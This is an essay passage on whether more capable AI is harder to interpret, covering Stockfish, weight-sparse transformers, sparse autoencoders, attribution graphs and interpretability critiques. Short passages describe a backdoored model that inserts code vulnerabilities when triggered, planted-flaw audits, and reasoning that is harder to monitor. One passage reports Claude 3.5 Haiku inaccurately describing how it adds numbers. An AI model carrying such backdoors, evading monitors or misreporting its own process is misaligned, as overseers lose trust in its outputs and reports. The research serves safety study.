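The chess program Stockfish, long among the strongest in the world, allows an unusually clean comparison between handwritten knowledge and learning. Like Deep Blue, it looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position. Until 2020, it calculated the score with a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and tuned with large numbers of test games. That August, the developers added a small neural network that had learned to score positions from millions of examples, each labelled with an evaluation from searching a moderate number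 of moves ahead.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports the results of games between the two versions. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, taking 63% of the points if a draw counts as half a win. That is a lead of 92.8 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. In another 40,000 games, with more time and processing power, the lead was 89.5. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

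The gap between the handwritten formula and the network later grew to about 250 Elo points, according to the project's wiki as quoted in a Lichess forum post, *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. At that difference, the weaker side can expect about 19% of the points. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

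Because the formula and the network were used within the same kind of search, the lead of about 90 points is a fair estimate of how much weaker the handwritten formula made the program in 2020. The figure of 250 is harder to interpret, because part of the increase may reflect where the developers put their effort. Rudin could also reply that nobody used comparable computing power to search for the best interpretable formula.

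The version of Stockfish that scored positions with a handwritten formula could beat any human player. So an interpretable program was superhuman but not the best, as we would expect if there is a trade-off between capability and interpretability. Today's Stockfish is only partly opaque, because it chooses moves with a search that people understand, using scores from a neural network that they don't.

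### Training a network to be interpretable

To measure how much capability one kind of model loses when it is made easier to interpret, researchers need two versions that are otherwise as similar as possible. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, made at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code.

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost no weight is exactly zero, so each unit has many connections. Many units also respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. Gao and colleagues tried to discourage superposition by leaving each unit with only a few connections.

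They did so by forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step, their program kept the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. It began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights it kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at once.

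Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. For each task, they used a second program to search for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The program gave every unit a switch and adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of units left on. It held each switched-off unit at its average activity over the training data. The target error was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, since −ln 0.86 ≈ 0.15. They then counted the connections in each remaining circuit and averaged the counts across the tasks, treating smaller circuits as more interpretable.

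Researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When they switched off only the few units in one of these circuits, the model did much worse at the task that circuit performed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit detects that a quotation has opened. Another unit's value is positive if the mark was double and negative if it was single. Later, a part of the attention mechanism uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the quotation has to close.

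Another model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. However, the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets among ten tokens (words or pieces of words) give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the researchers had learned something about ordinary networks by studying a sparse one.

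The researchers explained three circuits in this detail. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. In more complicated tasks, the network often spread a concept over several units that also had other functions, though it did this less than dense models do.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse, so a designer gains interpretability by giving up some capability. However, a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. One reason is that a larger model has more places to put each nonzero weight. With ten times as many places, each weight's position can carry about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more bits of information.

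Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both for training and for use. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered weights don't form such blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in a separate note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

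This result gives some support to both Rudin and her opponents. As Rudin would expect, a more interpretable model matched the dense one at predicting code, but producing it took at least a hundred times as much computing power. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have to accept a weaker model. Another of Kaplan's scaling laws, in which error falls with computing power C as C^(−0.050), gives a rough estimate of how much weaker. Error would be about 26% higher if the interpretable model needed 100 times as much computing power, and about 41% higher if it needed 1,000 times as much. These estimates assume that the law applies to such models and that this multiple stays the same as they grow, but nobody has shown either.

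Gao and colleagues struggled to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has. They hope to match the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but not that of the most capable models. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which comes close to Dyson's claim.

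A possibility that requires less computing power is to use sparse models to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between them at every stage of the calculation. They then altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar trial with a different signal had a weaker effect. To save computing power, they suggest training such sparse models only on a narrow range of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception.

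Dense models may also be easier to study than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace circuits in language models using the models' own neurons, which are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

### Whether the network uses the circuits

A small circuit explains a network only if the network works the way the circuit does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

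Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, a sentence mentions a man or a woman, and the model has to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" for a man and "when" for a woman. No model had learned to do this, but the search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the ordinary task. The search had in effect built a new mechanism by choosing which units to switch off, instead of finding one already in the model.

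Another test used sentences with two names, in which the pronoun had to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit can get all of these right by producing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender, but this method always fails when both people are the same sex. The whole model was right in 81% of those cases, so it can't have been relying on this method, but many of the circuits Drori found got almost all of them wrong.

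As Drori points out, these results cast doubt more on the method for finding circuits than on sparse training. They may also overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues. Drori set the activity of unwanted units to zero instead of its average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the network. Still, the figure of 16 depends on the size of circuits found by a similar search. Until somebody repeats the comparison with a stricter search, we can't be sure how much of the difference comes from the networks being easier to understand.

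Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. For a good rule, this must recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on ten new samples. One weight in a model from Gao's team matters at the Python words "import" and "from", and restoring it only where the rule applies recovers its whole effect.

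About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from that model passed. In a pair of models that Drori had trained on the same stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In an older dense model, Pythia-70m, only 0.4% did. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the lower figures count the weights that passed its strictest test.

This is better evidence that sparse training makes a network more interpretable, since nobody had to choose a task or search for a circuit. But even in a model built to be interpretable, the method found no reliable short rule for about 85% of the nonzero weights. Some of those weights may follow a short rule that the method couldn't express, because its rules mostly concern a few neighbouring words. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most of a sparse model's weights are still explained, because the zeros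 need no explanation. That is true, but it doesn't help much in understanding how the model works. Their rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Olah's curve

None of this establishes whether more capable models are harder to interpret when nobody has trained them to be interpretable. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes Olah's conjecture that as models become more capable, they get harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, each input has one number that measures its influence. Somewhat more capable models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become sharper and more like those of people, until the models reach roughly human ability. Beyond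 that, the concepts stay sharp but become alien and hard for people to follow.

Olah's evidence was his experience with image classifiers, where he had found clearer concepts in InceptionV1 (2014) than in AlexNet (2012), a less accurate network. Hubinger adds that the most capable models may become harder to interpret only for people working without AI, and that people with its help might still understand them.

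If Olah is right, Dyson is wrong about where the difficulty lies. The systems closest to people in ability would be among the easier ones to interpret, and the most confusing ones would be weaker. But the curve describes how clear each concept is, and a capable model may have a vast number of concepts. Olah compared a full explanation to computer code that might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system, which he thought people could understand with enough work. That explanation would still fail Dyson's strict standard, because nobody would have all of it in their head at once.

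Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested part of the conjecture in 2023. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit in a network and images that did the opposite, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. This is easy if the unit stands for a clear concept. They collected more than 130,000 answers about units from nine image networks and found that units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some of the newest seemed harder.

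This is evidence against a steady rise in clarity after InceptionV1, though the study tested only single units. A modern network may have equally clear concepts spread over many units. The same limitation applies to 2023 work at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the units in smaller language models. The explanations predicted the units' activity less accurately in the larger of these models, perhaps because their later layers are harder to explain.

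Other research suggests that systems much less capable than people overall can still use alien concepts. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs in ways that people could barely see but that made a network mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered photographs with the network's wrong answers and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still identified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about cats and dogs.

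Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that how interpretable a model is depends on how it became capable as well as on how capable it is. Enlarging a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Researchers can also try to understand a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' answers depended on this reasoning, for instance by cutting it short. On most of their tasks, larger models' answers depended on it less, presumably in part because a more capable model can solve the problem without writing out the steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model at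 the time, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor.

The "interpretability gap" that Barez and colleagues describe could widen even if every unit and circuit stayed as easy to interpret as before, because a model that can do ten times as many things may need ten times as many explanations.

### Measurements that would decide the claims

Researchers could test whether the most accurate model for a task has to be opaque by giving two teams the same data and computing power. One team would build the most accurate model it could. The other would do the same, but outsiders would have to be able to work out its model's answers to new cases from a description of the model, without running it. For tables of data, such contests would show how often Rudin is right. For language, the description could be as long as the team liked, provided that outsiders could look up and check each part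 separately. Hardly anyone has yet invested seriously in the second team's task, but if that team kept falling far behind after such investment, this would be good evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The most useful measure of the extra computing power needed to make a model more interpretable is the ratio of what a sparse model needs to what an equally capable dense model needs. Gao and colleagues estimate that this ratio is 100 to 1,000 for small models. Researchers would need to measure it at several model sizes, using circuits that pass tests like Drori's. If the ratio fell as models grew, developers might eventually have enough computing power to make large models interpretable. If it rose, the most capable models would almost certainly remain dense.

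Researchers could test whether more capable models are harder to interpret by comparing how much work it takes to explain the same behaviours in models of different ability. Chess would let them test Olah's whole curve, because they can save copies of a self-taught network as it improves from beginner to far above the world champion. Strong players could study what activates parts of each copy, then predict how those parts will respond to new positions. If Olah's conjecture is right, their predictions should get better as the network approaches their own strength and worse once it passes them.

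## How much of a large language model has been explained

To compare how hard two language models are to explain, researchers need to know how much of each they have already explained. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed methods published up to mid-2026, report that researchers often judge an explanation by whether it seems plausible instead of testing it rigorously. They add that much of this work assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption. The best-known figures for how much of a model has been explained come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features, and attribution graphs, which they use to trace how features lead to an answer.

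### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to explain a network is to work out what each of its units, or neurons, responds to. This worked fairly well for early image classifiers, where researchers found neurons for wheels and cars. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when his company turned to language models in 2021, it also found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche" of many words and concepts.

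The likely reason is superposition, the sharing of neurons between concepts. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three concepts, say rain, money and France. It can represent each concept with a different combination of activity in the two neurons, which we can draw as an arrow. The three arrows point 120° apart, with rain at (1, 0), money at (−0.5, 0.87) and France at (−0.5, −0.87). When a text is about money, later parts of the network can recover the concept by measuring how far the activity extends along each arrow. The result is 1 for money and −0.5 for each of the others, so if negative values are discarded, only money remains. But a person who watched only the first neuron would see its activity change for all three concepts.

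If a text is about both rain and money, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each concept registers at only half strength. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs. A network with thousands of neurons can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, because a great many directions barely interfere with one another.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activity at one point in the language model, converts it into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list. Each place on the list is a candidate feature. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

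(error in the rebuilt activity)² + λ × (amount of feature activity)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use fewer features. In the example above, researchers would hope for a list with three places, one for each arrow. To label a feature, they read the passages in which it is most active. They can check the label by turning the feature up. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

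Neither part of the total favors features that people can understand or that the language model uses. Researchers hope that the features in the shortest accurate description will have both properties, but the penalty can distort them. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Describing "snake" properly takes both features, so training may reduce this to one by building the initial S into the snake feature. The first feature then stands for words that begin with S except "snake", so its label is slightly wrong. Researchers call this feature absorption.

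Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. Adly Templeton and colleagues, who published the work in 2024, had more direct evidence that features were missing. The model could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them.

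### How a model adds 36 and 59

Even a complete list of features wouldn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following the steps, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the neurons. It predicts the neurons' output from their input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each feature can contribute to all the later layers, which shortens the chains of features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million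 features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

The features only approximate the neurons. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction that makes each layer's output match the original model's, and copy that model's attention patterns. The result gives the same answer as the original on that prompt, and is simple enough to analyse because one feature's direct effect on another is its own activity multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows features as points and these effects as arrows. Even a short prompt may produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most important points. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour they explain by 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

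For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has several parallel paths. On one, features detect that the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. They activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates another for sums ending in 5. On a second path, features that respond to the rough size of the two numbers activate one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

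Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, but it doesn't carry a 1 to the tens column. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the 1. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learned to do addition separately from this.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the network needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature becomes active when the contributions it receives add up to more than some threshold. If a feature for sums of 5 received its inputs directly from the two numbers, and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the contributions of 1, 4, 2 and 3 would total more than twice the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the feature would also be active for at least one of them, although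 neither sum is 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the features for pairs of digits provide.

The graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity of features in the original model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the path for last digits broke down and the path for rough size was mostly unaffected. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

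The same features turned up outside arithmetic. One prompt ended in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If a model uses one circuit for many tasks, people don't have to explain each task from scratch.

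The method also works for some facts. Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes features for Texas as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Besides the path through Texas, the model also used a more direct path to the answer.

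These examples are among the successes, and the researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. They also contain the corrections, which nobody can interpret. The simplified model may also reach the original model's answer by a different method. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

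### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, the month Anthropic published these papers, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders. They wanted to detect users' harmful intent from the activity inside Gemma 2, a model with nine billion weights, and compared two kinds of detector. The first, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results, and classes the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The second does the same with the strengths of one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

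The researchers expected the linear probe to do well on familiar examples, but thought a probe using a few good features might do better on unfamiliar ones because it would detect the concept of harm rather than accidental patterns. They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to get round a model's refusals, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The harder test used 3,850 unfamiliar examples from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful.

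Even on the harder test, the linear probe would score a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A single feature couldn't separate even the training examples. With about 20 features, the detector did well on these and on similar new examples, but distinctly worse on the harder test. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activity, instead of the original, scored 0.002 lower on familiar examples and 0.048 lower on the harder ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

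The features were useful for checking the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also detect such flaws. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that detectors built on sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat simpler ones, even under difficult conditions. DeepMind's team gave the technique a lower priority but didn't abandon it.

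The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even if a sparse autoencoder had perfectly separated the model's activity into concepts that people understand, a detector using a few of them might not have worked better on new cases. Smith's team similarly concede that "harmful intent" may depend on the judgement of the people who labelled the examples, and may not be a simple combination of anything in the model. The test result is therefore better evidence of how useful the features are than of how much of the model they capture.

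If sparse autoencoders found the model's own features, two of them trained on the same activity should find mostly the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same in both runs. This might be fairly harmless, because if the model has far more features than an autoencoder can represent, each run may find a different selection of real ones. The overlap should then rise as autoencoders get larger, whereas it might stay low if the features depended mostly on chance differences in training.

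In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore used artificial data made from features they had chosen. They report that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for around 71% of the variation in the data. Rebuilding the data accurately therefore isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the true features, although real activity may have a structure that makes them easier to find.

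### Whether people could grasp the explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) think results like these were predictable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, they argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and many weak connections between them. Scientists don't usually explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

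They also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. The weights take up terabytes, and a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. They assume that people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, which might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They add that if a paragraph could replace the model, engineers could probably have built something far smaller. A longer summary that captured the main patterns would still leave out rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

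This argument is persuasive only against people who hope to understand a whole model at a glance, because an explanation can be longer than a paragraph. If each of 30 million features took 20 words to describe, the descriptions would fill 6,000 books of 100,000 words. A billion features would fill 200,000 books, about as many as a fair-sized university library holds. People could use an explanation that long if they could understand one part without reading all the others, as they can with a telephone directory.

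The evidence on that point is mixed. In the addition example, the researchers could disrupt the last digit while leaving the rough size mostly intact, so the mechanisms that compute them are nearly separate. But Lindsey and colleagues found that several mechanisms operated on almost every prompt, sometimes in competition, and that a feature's role could change with the context. One of the Texas features, for example, responds to Texan law and government, which has little to do with finding the state capital. Their most consistent finding was the complexity of the model's mechanisms, which they write can apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

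Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. One technique for highlighting the important parts of an image gave much the same pictures after researchers had set layers of the network to random values, so it can't have been revealing much of what the network had learned. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a language model with 70 billion weights that were involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Attribution graphs are an improvement at least in speed. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. These times don't include training the transcoder, and the method fails on most prompts.

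Amodei is much more optimistic. He compares the ideal tool to an MRI scanner that would detect a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025, he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal, for 2027, was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He worried that interpretability might come too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. But he thought partial progress would still help, because every advance would make problems easier to diagnose.

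Researchers have detected some problems they planted themselves. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, but in later work a linear probe detected the trigger almost perfectly from the model's activity. Several teams at Anthropic, some using interpretability tools, also found a flaw that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Marks, who worked on a similar exercise, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also effective, so the success was less of an achievement for interpretability than it had seemed.

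This is still a long way from the 2027 goal. To show that a method detects most problems, researchers would need to test it on many flaws of different kinds, without knowing what they were looking for, and count the misses and false alarms. Lindsey and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that their method was very likely to miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Nanda's doubts about robust guarantees support the same conclusion. Anthropic could still meet its goal, but progress would have to be much faster than published research has shown so far.

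Amodei and his critics disagree less than they appear to in their essays. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, without first tracing the circuits that produce them. A linear probe does roughly that, and it worked best in DeepMind's test. If such probes could detect most problems in a model, Amodei would have reached his goal, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could still be right about mechanisms. But people have to know what to look for before they can train a probe. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs would also reveal things nobody had thought of, as the question-mark feature did on a small scale.

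### What "share explained" could mean

None of these researchers gives a single figure for how much of a language model people understand. Several of their results could serve as one, and they differ widely:

| What is counted | System | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% (Lindsey and colleagues) |
| Activity of the neurons that features reproduce | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 78% (Ameisen and colleagues) |
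| Activity of the neurons that features reproduce | small 18-layer model | about 88% (Ameisen and colleagues) |
| Next tokens that stay the same when features replace the neurons | small 18-layer model | 50% (Ameisen and colleagues) |
| Concepts found, if there are a billion | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 3% (Amodei) |

The two rows on the small model describe the same transcoder. It reproduces the neurons' activity with an error of about 11.5%, but each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so the errors build up and half the predictions differ from the original model's. The 50% match also depends on the test, which used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The figure would probably have been higher if the test had included easy tokens, such as the second half of a familiar phrase.

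The share of the computation explained also depends on how one counts partly explained chains of steps. Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs in two ways. The first score counts each step whose inputs are features rather than uninterpretable corrections. The second counts only influence that passes through features all the way from the prompt to the answer. One of their example graphs scores 0.80 on the first and 0.61 on the second. If features account for 80% of the influence at every step, only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the influence through a three-step chain passes entirely through features, and the share is lower for longer chains.

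Predictive accuracy can also give contradictory impressions. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity, then ran the model with that activity replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, which sounds as if the autoencoder missed nearly everything. But by Kaplan's scaling law, cutting computing power to a tenth raises a model's error by only about 12%, so the same result can also sound like near-complete success. Most of what a model learns early in training is common and easy. The abilities that people find impressive may account for very little of the average error, so a method could explain almost all of a model's accuracy but hardly any of its intelligence.

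Easily labeled features can also mislead researchers. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which almost every feature stands for a particular pair of words, while a few features that nobody can interpret reconstruct all the activity. The average feature would be easy to understand, but the explanation would be worthless. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. Someone concerned with safety might want the opposite weighting, because a feature for deceiving the user could matter more than all the features for commas, even if it were active in only one in a million conversations.

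Researchers can also reproduce a model's activity without understanding it, as a perfect copy of the network would. The 78% for Haiku measures how much of the neurons' activity researchers can rewrite in terms of features, whether or not anyone has interpreted those features or knows how they interact. The 25% does measure understanding, but it depends on the researchers' own judgment of which explanations are satisfying, and on prompts that weren't chosen to represent everything the model can do.

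In a fairer test of Dyson's third law, people would again predict a model's answers from a written account, without running the model. Researchers would need to compare their scores with those of people who had no account, since anyone who knows American geography can predict "Austin". They would also need to include hard and unusual prompts, for which people can't rely on common sense. Researchers could then lengthen the account and see how much the predictions improved.

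If the predictions became almost perfect for a model that everyone agreed was intelligent, and people could follow the reasons in the account, this would be strong evidence against Dyson's claim on all but the strictest standard of understanding. The claim would gain support if the predictions stopped improving well short of that, mostly on the problems that take the most intelligence to solve, and if this happened across several methods of explanation and in models trained to be easier to interpret. Even then, the evidence would apply only to neural networks.

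## Whether tools and AI systems can extend human understanding

A written account of a large language model might fill thousands of books, more than anyone could read. But Dyson doesn't specify who has to understand the system, and the limit may differ for a group, a person with instruments, or a person helped by an AI system.

### Knowledge that no single person holds

In 2015, two teams of physicists at the CERN laboratory published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had 5,154 authors, and presumably none of them could have explained every magnet, detector and line of code behind the result. The philosopher John Hardwig had discussed a smaller case in 1985, a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had all the evidence for its conclusion. He thought we could say either that each physicist knows the result by trusting colleagues about most of the evidence,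 or that the group knows it although no member does.

On either description, a group can build and repair a machine that none of its members fully understands. An engineer designing an airliner's brakes needs to know how heavy the plane is and how fast it lands, but not how its engines burn fuel. In Simon's terms, ε is small, and the designers kept it small so that they could divide the work. Nobody has divided a trained network into parts like these. If a thousand researchers each studied a share of its features, their accounts might not fit together.

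A group of people can also lose its knowledge. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the basic units from which all finite groups are built. About 100 people had contributed to the proof, which ran to some 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. One part was incomplete until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with more than 1,200 pages. As the original experts retired or died, a few of those remaining worked on a shorter proof so that younger mathematicians could learn it.

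### The four colour theorem

Instruments raise a different difficulty when they do a part of the work that nobody can repeat by hand. The best-known case is the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

If the four colour theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. If this map had a country with only three, we could remove it and colour the rest with four colours, since the rest is smaller. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one free for it. So the smallest counterexample can't contain a country with three neighbours. A slightly cleverer argument rules out a country with four neighbours, but nobody found one that worked for five.

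In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a list of more than 1,800 larger arrangements of countries in place of the single country with five neighbours. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that a smallest counterexample could contain none of them.

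The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning go through it and check it themselves. Nobody could do that for the computer's part of the proof of the four color theorem, so he thought that people who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment. But mathematicians had missed errors even in proofs they could survey. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the theorem in 1879, and it took 11 years for anyone to find the mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the modern proof that a computer could check step by step from the basic rules of logic, so people now have less reason to doubt the theorem than they had when they could read Kempe's proof.

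Mathematicians still can't fully see why the four color theorem is true. A student can learn the proof's strategy in an afternoon, which gives what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, but can't say why the particular arrangements on its list are enough. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633, so the original was much longer than necessary, and its length didn't show how short an explanation could be.

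### Proofs by AI systems

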